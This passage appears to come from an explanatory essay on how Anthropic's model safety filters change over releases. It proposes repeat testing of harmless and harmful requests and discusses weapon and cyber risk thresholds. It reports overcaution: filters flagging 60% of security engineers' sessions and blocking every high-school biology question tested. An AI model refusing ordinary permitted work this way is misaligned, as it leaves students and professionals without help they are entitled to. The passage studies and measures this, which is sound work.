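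Anthropic could settle the question by running the same sample of harmless requests through every release, once at launch and again just before the next model arrives. Suppose the filter on one model starts by flagging 60% of security engineers' sessions and ends at 30%. If the next model starts at 60% again, the cycle of tightening and loosening is real, but if it starts at 30% and falls to 15%, the filters are loosening permanently. The test would also need to include difficult harmful requests, because a company could produce the second pattern by weakening its protections.

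Outsiders can run a rougher version by repeating June's test with 120 exam questions. Under the August rules, blocked high-school biology questions should have dropped from 15 out of 15 to nearly zero, while virology blocks stayed high. Running the same questions on the day a new Fable comes out would show whether Anthropic had resumed blocking schoolwork.

The next test may come when a model crosses one of Anthropic's risk thresholds. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. In cybersecurity, it placed the model in the lower of two risk tiers and said the model was getting closer to the higher one, which covers fully autonomous attacks using new techniques. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the second biology threshold either,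 but complained that nobody knows what result would count as crossing it. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Without a stated limit, a biologist can't tell from these numbers whether the next model's filter will be narrower or wider.
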